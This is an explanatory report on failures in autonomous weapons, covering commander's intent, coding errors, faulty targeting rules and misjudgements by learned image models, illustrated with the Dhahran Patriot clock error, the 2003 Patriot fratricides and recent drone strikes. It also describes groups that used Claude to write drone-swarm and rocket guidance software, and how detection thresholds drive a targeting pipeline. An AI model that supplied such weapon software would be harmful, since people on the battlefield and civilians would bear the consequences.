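# Cascading software failures in autonomous weapons and departures from a commander's intent

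## Autonomous weapons, commander's intent and unintended engagements

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Some are old and fairly simple, such as a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Newer ones use software trained on images to tell a tank from a tractor. In both cases, people use code, rules and training data to determine in advance what the weapon will attack, and the weapon applies them later in places its makers never saw. A mistake in any of them can cause an unintended attack. Errors can also spread in a cascade, where one wrong output becomes the input to the next action, or through a whole fleet that has the same flaw.

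Judging whether an attack was unwanted requires a record of what people wanted. Armed forces keep such a record in the statement of commander's intent, and much of the difficulty with autonomous weapons comes from trying to encode that statement in a machine.

### Who selects the target

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes people for routinely conflating the competing terms. The definitions used here come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

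The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further action by its operator. The Israeli Harpy, on the market since the early 1990s, is a reasonable example, though Just Security says only that it is "arguably" one. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use weapon that circles an area searching for a target and then dives into it. It attacks radar transmitters, and its launch crew chooses the area to search but not the particular transmitter.

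A supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can watch it and halt it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", in the Department of Defense's words. The Phalanx gun on US warships works this way in its automatic mode. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer classifies the missile as a threat and opens fire, and a sailor can order it to stop. Marketing material is an unreliable guide to which weapons belong in this category. According to Just Security, the American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on every target. An Altius operated that way is semi-autonomous.

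Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Their software may still find possible targets, rank them and time the shot. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could chase a chosen target after losing the radio link, but a pilot flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive.

The Department of Defense counts an operator as having selected targets if they choose a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not if they choose a general class, such as one model of tank. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous when ordered to hit the six tanks in a particular orchard and autonomous when ordered to hit any tank of that model. This is partly why people still argue about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 United Nations report described in use against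 retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts call it fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out its strike missions.

Weapons are also commonly described as having a human in the loop (semi-autonomous), on the loop (supervised) or out of the loop (autonomous with no supervision). US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this does not mean a person must approve each shot, though readers often take it that way. An officer who studies an area, judges an autonomous weapon suitable for it and launches the weapon has exercised the required judgment, even if the weapon does everything afterwards alone. The officer's intent therefore has to be built into the weapon before launch.

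### Commander's intent

The enemy can move after an officer issues orders, and a radio failure can prevent the officer from updating them. Armies therefore tell subordinates what an operation is for as well as what to do. In US Army doctrine, a statement of commander's intent covers the operation's purpose, key tasks and end state. The purpose is the reason for the operation in terms of the larger campaign. The key tasks are those the force as a whole must accomplish, whichever unit carries them out. The end state is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation is over, for friendly troops, the enemy, the ground and the civilians living there. Commanders keep the statement short because leaders two levels down have to remember it when they cannot contact headquarters.

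Suppose a brigade must get a supply column across a river by dark. The purpose is to relieve a garrison on the far side, the key tasks are to take the bridge and hold the far bank, and the end state is a standing bridge in friendly hands with the column across it. A lieutenant's written order is only to destroy enemy armour near the bridge. She arrives to find an enemy tank in the middle of the span and holds fire until it moves, because a charge big enough to destroy the tank might also drop the bridge, and the garrison would then starve. Her order doesn't mention preserving the bridge, but she infers the need to do so from the purpose.

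If a loitering munition is to carry out the commander's order, somebody must first translate it into criteria that a computer can compare with sensor readings: a box on the map, a time window, the image class "tank", and a threshold for how good the match must be. The tank on the bridge meets these criteria, so the munition dives. The encoded order includes nothing about the bridge or the garrison. An engineer can fix this case by adding a rule against attacks within fifty metres of a bridge, but that rule does little for other situations that nobody foresaw, which are the ones commander's intent exists to cover.

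An article in Just Security gives a harder example. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The article leaves open whether the drones may hunt them one by one, but says that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. A human squadron leader could decide based on the purpose of the strike. If it was meant to stop a counter-attack, the tanks have already stopped, and the ammunition might be better kept. If it was meant to wear down enemy armour before next week, the hunt makes sense. Both purposes produce the same encoded order, so the order does not show which one applies.

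Software can now, to some extent, take in a statement of intent in plain English and reason from it. The company Scale AI already promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out operations of several steps. As of April 2026, though, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put a frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had said that such models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Even a much better model would change the problem more than remove it. The weapon would no longer follow fixed rules, so carrying out the commander's intent would depend on whether the model interpreted the purpose as the commander meant it, including the parts the commander thought too obvious to write down.

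### Failure and unintended engagement

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". The "or" in that last phrase means that a system can fail even when it works as designed. The munition at the bridge did exactly what its designers built it to do, but it still failed because it did not do what anyone intended.

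The directive's list of possible causes is explicitly incomplete. It includes software coding errors, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, lost communications, cyber-attacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Coding errors were already on the list when the first version of the directive came out in November 2012, and the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy organisation, quoted them at the time.

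The dangerous outcome of a failure is an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". Many failures hurt nobody, such as when a drone does not launch. The Department of Defense counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement, and judges the damage by the law of war, the rules of engagement and commander's intent. Its directive does not define commander's intent, so the definition has to come from the doctrine above. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may shoot, and they are often stricter than the law. For instance, a government may forbid fire across a border where the law would permit it.

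The department explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. This allows some risk, since a weapon that never fires would be safe but useless.

Whether an engagement is lawful and whether it fits the commander's intent are different questions. In the bridge example, the tank is a lawful target. If no civilians are nearby, destroying it may break no law even if the munition also drops the span, but losing the bridge wrecks the operation. Suppose instead that the tank's crew climb out with their hands up and an autonomous gun kills them. The bridge stands and the column crosses by dark, so the operation achieves its purpose, but the laws of war forbid attacks on people who have surrendered. Who answers for such an attack when a malfunction caused it is a separate legal question. An unlawful engagement can also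 be entirely intended, as when a commander deliberately orders the killing of prisoners.

### Coding error, faulty logic and unintended inference

The directive's list of causes groups together problems that need different remedies. Three kinds of error can arise inside the weapon's software without enemy interference or crew error. For example, a munition might be ordered to attack tanks inside a defined area between 14:00 and 16:00.

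A coding error causes a program to depart from its specification. For example, a specification might give the attack window in local time, but the programmer writes the code to use Universal Time. In a region three hours ahead of Universal Time, a window meant to open at 14:00 local time would open at 17:00, when friendly troops may already have moved in.

A program has faulty logic when it correctly follows a specification that gives the wrong result. Suppose the planners wrote "any tank inside the box" because they assumed that their own tanks would be elsewhere, but their tanks arrive early. The munition destroys a friendly tank, which soldiers call fratricide, although every line of code is correct. Even a careful reviewer who compares the code with the specification will find nothing wrong.

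An unintended inference is a conclusion that a learned model draws from its data or orders without its makers or users intending it. For example, if nearly every tank in the training photographs had a long gun barrel, the model might come to rely on long horizontal tubes and classify a mobile crane with its boom lowered as a tank. Reading the code would not reveal this rule, because nobody wrote it. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes more broadly that learning systems can "identify and exploit opportunities that their designers did not foresee".

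One practical way to tell these failures apart is by what an engineer would have to change. A coding error requires a change to the code, and faulty logic requires a change to the specification. An unintended inference calls for different training data, a different model or a narrower task for the existing model. In hacking, an outsider has altered the software or its inputs, so the first remedy is to keep that outsider out. In operator error, the weapon works properly but receives a wrong order, as when a soldier types in the wrong map reference.

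The causes of an unintended engagement sometimes overlap. A painted plywood decoy is enemy action, but it works only because the model misidentifies it. A badly designed screen can make it easy for an operator to type the wrong map reference. In such cases, naming both causes is usually more useful than arguing over which was the real one.

### Use in combat

This is no longer hypothetical, though the evidence is thinner than the headlines suggest. The best-known case is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut around mid-2024. New Scientist made it public on 10 June 2026, in an article that the Oxford Internet Institute lists as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which the onboard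 AI was to find and attack any target in a set area. The operators had no video and no link to the drones. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later inspected the area, and from what they found the team put the toll at "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives the toll as at least two combatants.

All these reports go back to one man, whose company makes drones. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places the test near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, still used the qualifier "if confirmed". Nobody saw the attacks, so the number of dead was inferred from wreckage and bodies. There was also only one trial. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of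 Ars Technica's coverage, reports a Ukrainian commander as saying that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. It also points to the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians. Under an order as broad as "anything in this area", the drones could have killed either while still following the order.

The Bakhmut test is evidence that autonomous weapons have been used, and Kokhanovskyy did not describe it as a malfunction. Russia has also fielded such weapons. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition.

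A Russian strike on 6 July 2026 comes closer to an unintended engagement. An experimental AI-guided drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), which draws on the New York Times. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that forensic analysis of the drone found it was flying without a link to an operator and steering with a commercial Nvidia chip, a type that Nvidia does not sell in Russia but that resale markets supply.

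Whether the drone was autonomous in the strict sense depends on how its operators specified the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim". If the category was propane tanks in general, the drone fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon. If they had selected the tanks at that one station, it was arguably semi-autonomous, even if it flew without human control. The type of error is just as hard to determine from the outside. A bug in the steering code, a route planned without that building, a vision model that misjudged the distance to the wall or a damaged wing could each have produced the same result.

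## Coding errors and faulty targeting rules

### The clock error at Dhahran

Investigators usually need access to a weapon's code to work out what kind of error made it fail. Auditors had that access after a Patriot air defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that 97 people were wounded and that no Patriots were launched at the missile. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed the officials who maintained the software, studied the programs and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. The figures below come from GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

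A Patriot battery first searches the sky with its whole radar beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, its computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where the object should appear next. The computer then processes only the part of the radar return that falls inside a window, called the range gate, around that position. If the object appears in the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds empty sky and cannot track the missile.

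The prediction needed an accurate time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary. Its digits (0.000110011001100...) repeat forever, as those of one third do in decimal. The computer's registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so the remaining digits were cut off. GAO's figures are consistent with a value cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by about 0.000000095. Each tick of the clock added that much error, so after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the calculated time was about 0.34 seconds too low.

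| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A Patriot loses its target once its range gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous operation. Alpha Battery, which was supposed to protect the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours. At that rate, its gate would have been two and a half gate-widths from the Scud.

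The gate was off by more than half a kilometre, though published distances differ and GAO's own numbers are slightly inconsistent. GAO's table gives 687 metres, but at the speed given in the text, 3,750 miles per hour, a Scud covers about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. The table's figure implies a missile about a fifth faster.

Israeli crews, who recorded data from their batteries, had found that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They could have calculated the 20-hour limit by scaling up the Israeli figure. Rebooting a battery reset its clock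 to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. The new software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

This counts as a coding error because engineers fixed it by correcting the arithmetic, without having to change what the Patriot should shoot at. But the way the Army used the system also contributed. The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2 and to move after a few hours in one place. The gate's shift would have stayed small under those conditions, because it grows with both running time and target speed. In 1991 the Army kept the same computers at fixed sites and used them against missiles flying at Mach 5. A reviewer who checked the code against the original requirements might well have passed it.

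Dhahran was also a failure to fire, not an unintended engagement. The same error in an attacking weapon could cause an unintended engagement, because a munition that predicts a moving target's position from its speed and a drifting clock will strike the wrong place and may hit someone else.

### The F-22s at the date line

In February 2007, twelve F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Okinawa on the type's first overseas deployment and had to turn back. The US Air Force has confirmed little about why. Its own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), mentions "a software issue affecting the aircraft's navigation system" on 11 February, which engineers corrected before the squadron set off again. When FlightGlobal asked about rumours that the trouble had to do with crossing the international date line, the Air Force said only that there had been a problem with the navigation software.

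Don Shepperd, a retired general, gave a fuller account on CNN later that month, and Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprinted parts of the transcript. According to iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash*, Shepperd said the navigation, communications and fuel systems all crashed at the line. iTnews adds that the trigger seems to have been the jump in longitude, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, and not the change of date. For example, a program that subtracts one longitude from the next to find how far the aircraft has moved could calculate a step of a hundredth of a degree as almost 360 degrees. This is only an illustration, as the Air Force has not published the real cause.

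Sources disagree on how many aircraft were affected. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* reports navigation failures in six of the twelve. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, relies on Shepperd's interview and writes that eight aircraft lost all their onboard computers. His main point, which holds for either count, is that testing failed to reveal what the software would do at the date line, even though everyone involved knew where the line was. The F-22 pilots could turn round and fly home, but an uncrewed weapon with the same fault would have had only its crashed computers to rely on.

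### Errors per thousand lines

A single imprecise conversion caused the failure at Dhahran, so it matters how many such mistakes a weapon's software is likely to contain. Scharre cites Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004), which puts the software industry's average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code and reports that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5.

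Scharre notes that the F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code. At the average error rate, a program of that size would contain between 300,000 and 1 million errors, and at the best rate between 2,000 and 10,000. A loitering munition needs far less code, but if it had 100,000 lines, it would still contain 10 to 50 errors at the best rate.

These totals are rough because they assume that a huge program has the same error rate as the projects McConnell had in mind. Most errors aren't dangerous, and the totals don't show where the errors are. A misspelt menu and a drifting clock each count as one error. A count of coding errors may also omit a bad targeting rule that programmers implemented correctly.

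NASA reduced the number of errors in the space shuttle's software to zero. At the best rate above, it would have had 50 to 250. But the software had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers worked through them using a method so laborious that Scharre considers it unfeasible for programs of several million lines.

### Code written by AI

McConnell's figures describe code that people typed by hand more than twenty years ago. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) cites surveys in which the share of developers using an AI coding assistant rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024.

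*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is an instruction from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In force since 8 September 2026, it encourages developers to use AI but tells them to treat the code it produces as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. All AI-generated code, including automated tests, must go through much the same review as handwritten code, and reviewers must look explicitly for "logical errors" and "subtle bugs". Developers remain fully accountable for the result, which Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes to mean that staff could be held responsible when something goes wrong.

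The rules don't cover software that the department funds from its research, technology development and prototype budgets until that software enters acquisition or operational use. New autonomy software often begins as a prototype, so by the time the duty to review applies, a team may have years of AI-generated code to go through at once.

GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* quotes Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at a US Navy weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, as saying that his teams review AI-generated code and reject about 70 per cent of it before it reaches production. This is not an error rate, because engineers also reject code that is clumsy or that they got by asking the AI for the wrong thing, and nobody has said how many errors remain in the 30 per cent they keep. It does suggest that a team that skipped the review would put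 a lot of code into service that experienced engineers would have rejected.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a small group in Russia, probably freelancers, who began work on a swarm of explosive drones in mid-May 2026. They used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to write and test software that would coordinate the swarm, steer each drone to its target by camera and order the detonation. A small language model on board was to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. By design it could select targets, including a class labelled "person", and detonate without a human decision. The group ran the software in simulation and loaded low-level code onto real circuit boards before Anthropic banned the accounts. The company does not describe any flight, and it could not verify the group's claim to have received money from the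 Russian defence ministry.

A second group, in northern Yemen, used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. It then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic does not give the cause, which may have had nothing to do with software.

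Neither case gives an error rate to compare with McConnell's. The models are improving. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier they would not have been as good at optimising drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Errors per line may well be falling as a result. But McConnell's low rates came from rigorous testing as well as good programmers, and AI has made writing code much cheaper without making firing ranges and independent testers cheaper too. A handful of people can now produce the software for a swarm without the test organisation that a state programme would have. A second copy of a model can catch some mistakes when it reviews the code, but it will miss an error if both copies misread the task in the same way.

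Better programming does not fix a bad specification. The Russian group trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian systems on an allow list. If that list is based on equipment type, the drones would not attack a captured Russian vehicle with a Ukrainian crew. They could also attack Russian soldiers driving a captured Ukrainian vehicle.

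### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot batteries had trouble telling friend from enemy during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In eleven days they shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and a third allied aircraft destroyed a Patriot battery.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado. Scharre dates the incident to 24 March, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, dates it to 23 March. A battery's radar picked up the Tornado, and its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and that a battery may shoot down. Identification friend or foe (IFF), the system by which military aircraft identify themselves to friendly radars, should have marked the Tornado as friendly but did not. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the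 computer's classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had shown the same weakness. It was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Ding notes that testers had also known a Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or taught the crews about it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, one report on the shootdown concluded that the missile's computer routines had made the error possible. An Army investigation also criticised Patriot crews for trusting the system too readily.

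These findings point to faulty logic rather than a coding error. The computer compared the track with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Tornado met them. The criteria were too loose, since a friendly aircraft on an ordinary flight could satisfy them. Scharre and Ding don't explain why IFF failed on that flight. The task force's verdict is about IFF in general, and doesn't show whether the fault that night lay in the aircraft, the battery or the settings they were supposed to share.

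Two days later a Patriot radar mistakenly locked on to a US Air Force F-16. This made the battery look like a threat to the pilot, who destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding attributes the incident to the same IFF problem, and reports that pilots were already afraid to fly where Patriots were tracking because the radars so often locked on to them. Much less is known about this incident, and Ding does not say how the computer had classified the F-16, which mode the battery was in, or whether it was about to fire. The only weapon that fired was under the pilot's control throughout.

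The Navy pilot died on 2 April. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot crews had kept their batteries in standby to prevent automatic engagements. That day one battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into false missile trajectories, known as "ghost tracks".

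The operator switched the battery from standby to ready so that it could defend itself. But the battery was in automatic rather than semi-autonomous firing mode, which made it a supervised autonomous weapon in this report's terms. In automatic mode, a battery switched to ready engages any active threat. Switching to ready therefore amounted to an order to fire, which the operator either did not know or forgot in the rush. The battery launched a missile that hit an F/A-18C Hornet.

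Army investigators never established why the missile hit the Hornet. Scharre, citing correspondence with John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, suggests that the Hornet may have been nearby when the missile switched on its own seeker, which then locked on to the only real object around. Interference probably caused the ghost track, but this has not been proven. Ding treats IFF as central to all three incidents, but it plays no part in Scharre's account of the Hornet, because the battery fired at a supposed ballistic missile, which would not be expected to identify itself.

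Commanders had added the standby order to prevent a repeat of the Tornado accident. It shared a weakness with a rule against attacks near bridges, because both respond to a past accident. Standby stops automatic fire only until somebody has a reason to leave it. An incoming missile is such a reason, so the order gave no protection against a false report of one.

The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per encounter with a friendly aircraft. Scharre counts 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, two of them against friendly aircraft, which is 18 per cent. Ding gets 25 per cent from three incidents in 12 engagements, presumably by adding the F-16 to both numbers. The task force instead considered how often a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft, which was millions of times, given 60 batteries in the theatre and 41,000 coalition sorties.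 The failure rate by that measure was tiny but still too high, because a targeting rule that fails once in a million encounters will fail several times in several million. Testing such a rule 5,000 times before the war would have had about a one in 200 chance of revealing the failure.

### Procurement as a cause

In the Tornado case, testers had seen the faults and the Army went to war with them anyway, so luck in testing was not the problem. Ding attributes this to how armed forces buy software. Most military programmes follow the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds a system to match, and the people who will operate it first try it near the end, when changing the design has become slow and expensive. He expects this to produce confusing controls, keep developers from learning how people really use the system, and leave hazards found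 in testing unfixed.

Rival theories explain accidents by the complexity of the system or the discipline of the organisation that runs it. For Ding, the best evidence to distinguish his own theory from these would be an accident caused by a known weakness that the development process had left in place, that had not made the system more complex, and that more training could not have overcome.

The Tornado case comes close. Exercises had already exposed the Patriot's poor IFF, and operational tests had shown that it could misclassify aircraft as missiles. Raytheon, the main contractor, had been modernising the Patriot's software since 1985 but left user feedback until development was almost complete. The Army Research Laboratory later reviewed the system's history, initially to study operator vigilance, and warned against blaming the operators too much. The argument is weakest on training.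 If nobody had told the crews that the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile, telling them might have helped. Ding replies that a crew with a minute to decide and an unreliable IFF had too little information to overrule the computer. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what a better-trained crew would have done.

He largely concedes that the Hornet case does not support his argument, since the ghost tracks would have been hard to foresee during development. The firing mode might have been a better example, because controls that let a crew order a launch without realising it are badly designed.

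The Patriot failure at Dhahran, one of Ding's opening examples, supports his argument less than he suggests. He writes that specialists had a patch but did not give it priority because they doubted that crews would run a battery long enough to need it. According to GAO, the Project Office released the patch five days after it received the Israeli data, and getting it to the Gulf took another ten days, which Army officials blamed on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict in response to users' reports, which is close to what Ding recommends. Officials at the Army's own Project Office, not only contractors, misjudged how long crews ran their batteries, and American commanders had refused to attach data recorders because they feared an unexpected shutdown. Ding is right that the people who maintained the software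 did not know how others were using it, but a message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have solved the problem under any method of development.

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter would. Their displays did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so they had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this. He recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

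This is good evidence that procurement decisions can produce dangerous controls. It also casts some doubt on the idea that early advice from users would prevent them. Jaffe, who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, gave a user's advice at the design stage, and his managers overruled it.

Another reconstruction of the Vincennes shootdown points to faulty logic in the software. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, gathered evidence that Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with one that another ship had entered. The computer then gave 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have received the altitude of that descending aircraft. If that is what happened, the program worked as designed, but the design included no alert to tell the crew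 about the change. The crew may instead have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

Much of the evidence in such cases comes from people looking back after a disaster, but some of the evidence in the Vincennes case was gathered beforehand. A separate General Accounting Office audit drew on interviews that ended in March 1988, months before the shootdown, and listed shortcomings in how the Navy had tested Aegis. The test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version tested differed from the one that went to sea.

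Ding's third accident was a ship collision that did not involve a weapon. The destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's touch-screen steering let crew members in different places control different propellers, and the Navy had modernised the steering without asking its own experts on such designs. American safety investigators concluded that the design had made the crew's errors more likely. They also found the watch "acutely fatigued", and the crew had too little training on the system, so no one can tell from this collision how much the software mattered by itself.

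For contrast, Ding looks at the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with constant advice from users, made the planning tool for those flights. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, the programmers had it working properly within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that the likely result of a mistake was an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it. A 12-hour repair would have been too slow for the crew facing the Tornado, who had a minute to respond.

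The three accidents he studies all came from waterfall programmes, and the one success came from a programme built in short cycles. He doesn't examine any waterfall system that stayed safe, or any system with constant feedback that killed someone. His comparison shows convincingly how procurement can leave a known fault in a weapon, but not how often this happens or whether development in short cycles would lead to fewer accidents in combat.

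The Pentagon has adopted much of Ding's remedy. Under the Department of War's September 2026 instruction, software teams are to work in short cycles, with "continuous feedback" from users. Ding had warned that the department talked about such methods more than it used them.

Errors in autonomous weapons can also be harder to correct, because somebody must first notice the failure. Pilots knew about the Patriot's false locks because they were in the aircraft, and the Israelis found the clock error because they had kept recordings. A loitering munition that dives into the wrong vehicle destroys itself and any data it had stored. If it was flying without a radio link, its makers may never learn about the error.

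## Wrong inferences by learned models

An engineer could point to the arithmetic that made the Patriot fail at Dhahran, but a learned model has no equivalent line of code. Its makers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and training software adjusts millions of internal numbers until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The resulting targeting rule is spread across all those numbers, and engineers can find out what it is mainly by testing the model on more pictures.

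### From pixels to an attack

The Russian V2U, the loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, reportedly uses a trained version of YOLOv5, an image-recognition program that anyone can download (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*).

YOLOv5 usually shrinks each camera frame to 640 by 640 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a frame has about 1.2 million. The network multiplies small patches of these numbers by its trained weights and adds up the results, then does the same to those sums, layer after layer. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes, such as a wheel or a turret. The last layer covers the frame with about 25,000 overlapping boxes. For each box, it produces one number for whether the box contains any object and another for each class in the training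 data, such as "tank" or "truck". A box's score for "tank" is its object number multiplied by its "tank" number.

Ordinary code then turns scores into action. It discards every box that scores below a threshold, say 0.6, and merges boxes that overlap. A weapon's software might require the same detection in several consecutive frames, then steer to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and dive. Russia has not published how the V2U handles this stage. In any such design, a person has to choose the threshold, and lowering it means the weapon will overlook fewer tanks but attack more tractors by mistake.

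Bondar also writes that the V2U recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which assigns a class to every object it detects and processes one frame at a time, so it cannot detect motion. Perhaps other software on the drone handles motion, or the description is imprecise. The difference matters because a weapon that follows anything that moves and stands out will make different mistakes from one trained to recognise trucks.

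### Scenes unlike the training data

On pictures similar to the training set, a detection score of 0.9 can behave like a probability, so that about nine in ten boxes with that score contain tanks. Training does not guarantee this for other pictures.

The network adds up the evidence for a class into a total, *z*, which can be any number, and then converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 3 becomes 0.95, and a total of 6 becomes 0.998. The model that learned to recognize tanks by their long horizontal tubes may score a crane higher than a tank, because a crane's boom is longer than any gun barrel in the training photographs and may add more to the total. The formula contains no term for how unfamiliar the picture is. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar scenes, but they have to tune that on examples too.

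In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a similar failure in an experimental US Air Force target recogniser. The program had done well with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy there at about 25 per cent, according to Fudzilla's *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021). The headline of *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* indicates that the program's own estimate was 90 per cent. The test changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Recognisers have improved since 2021, but the gap between 90 and 25 per cent illustrates why a model's own confidence is poor evidence that it is right.

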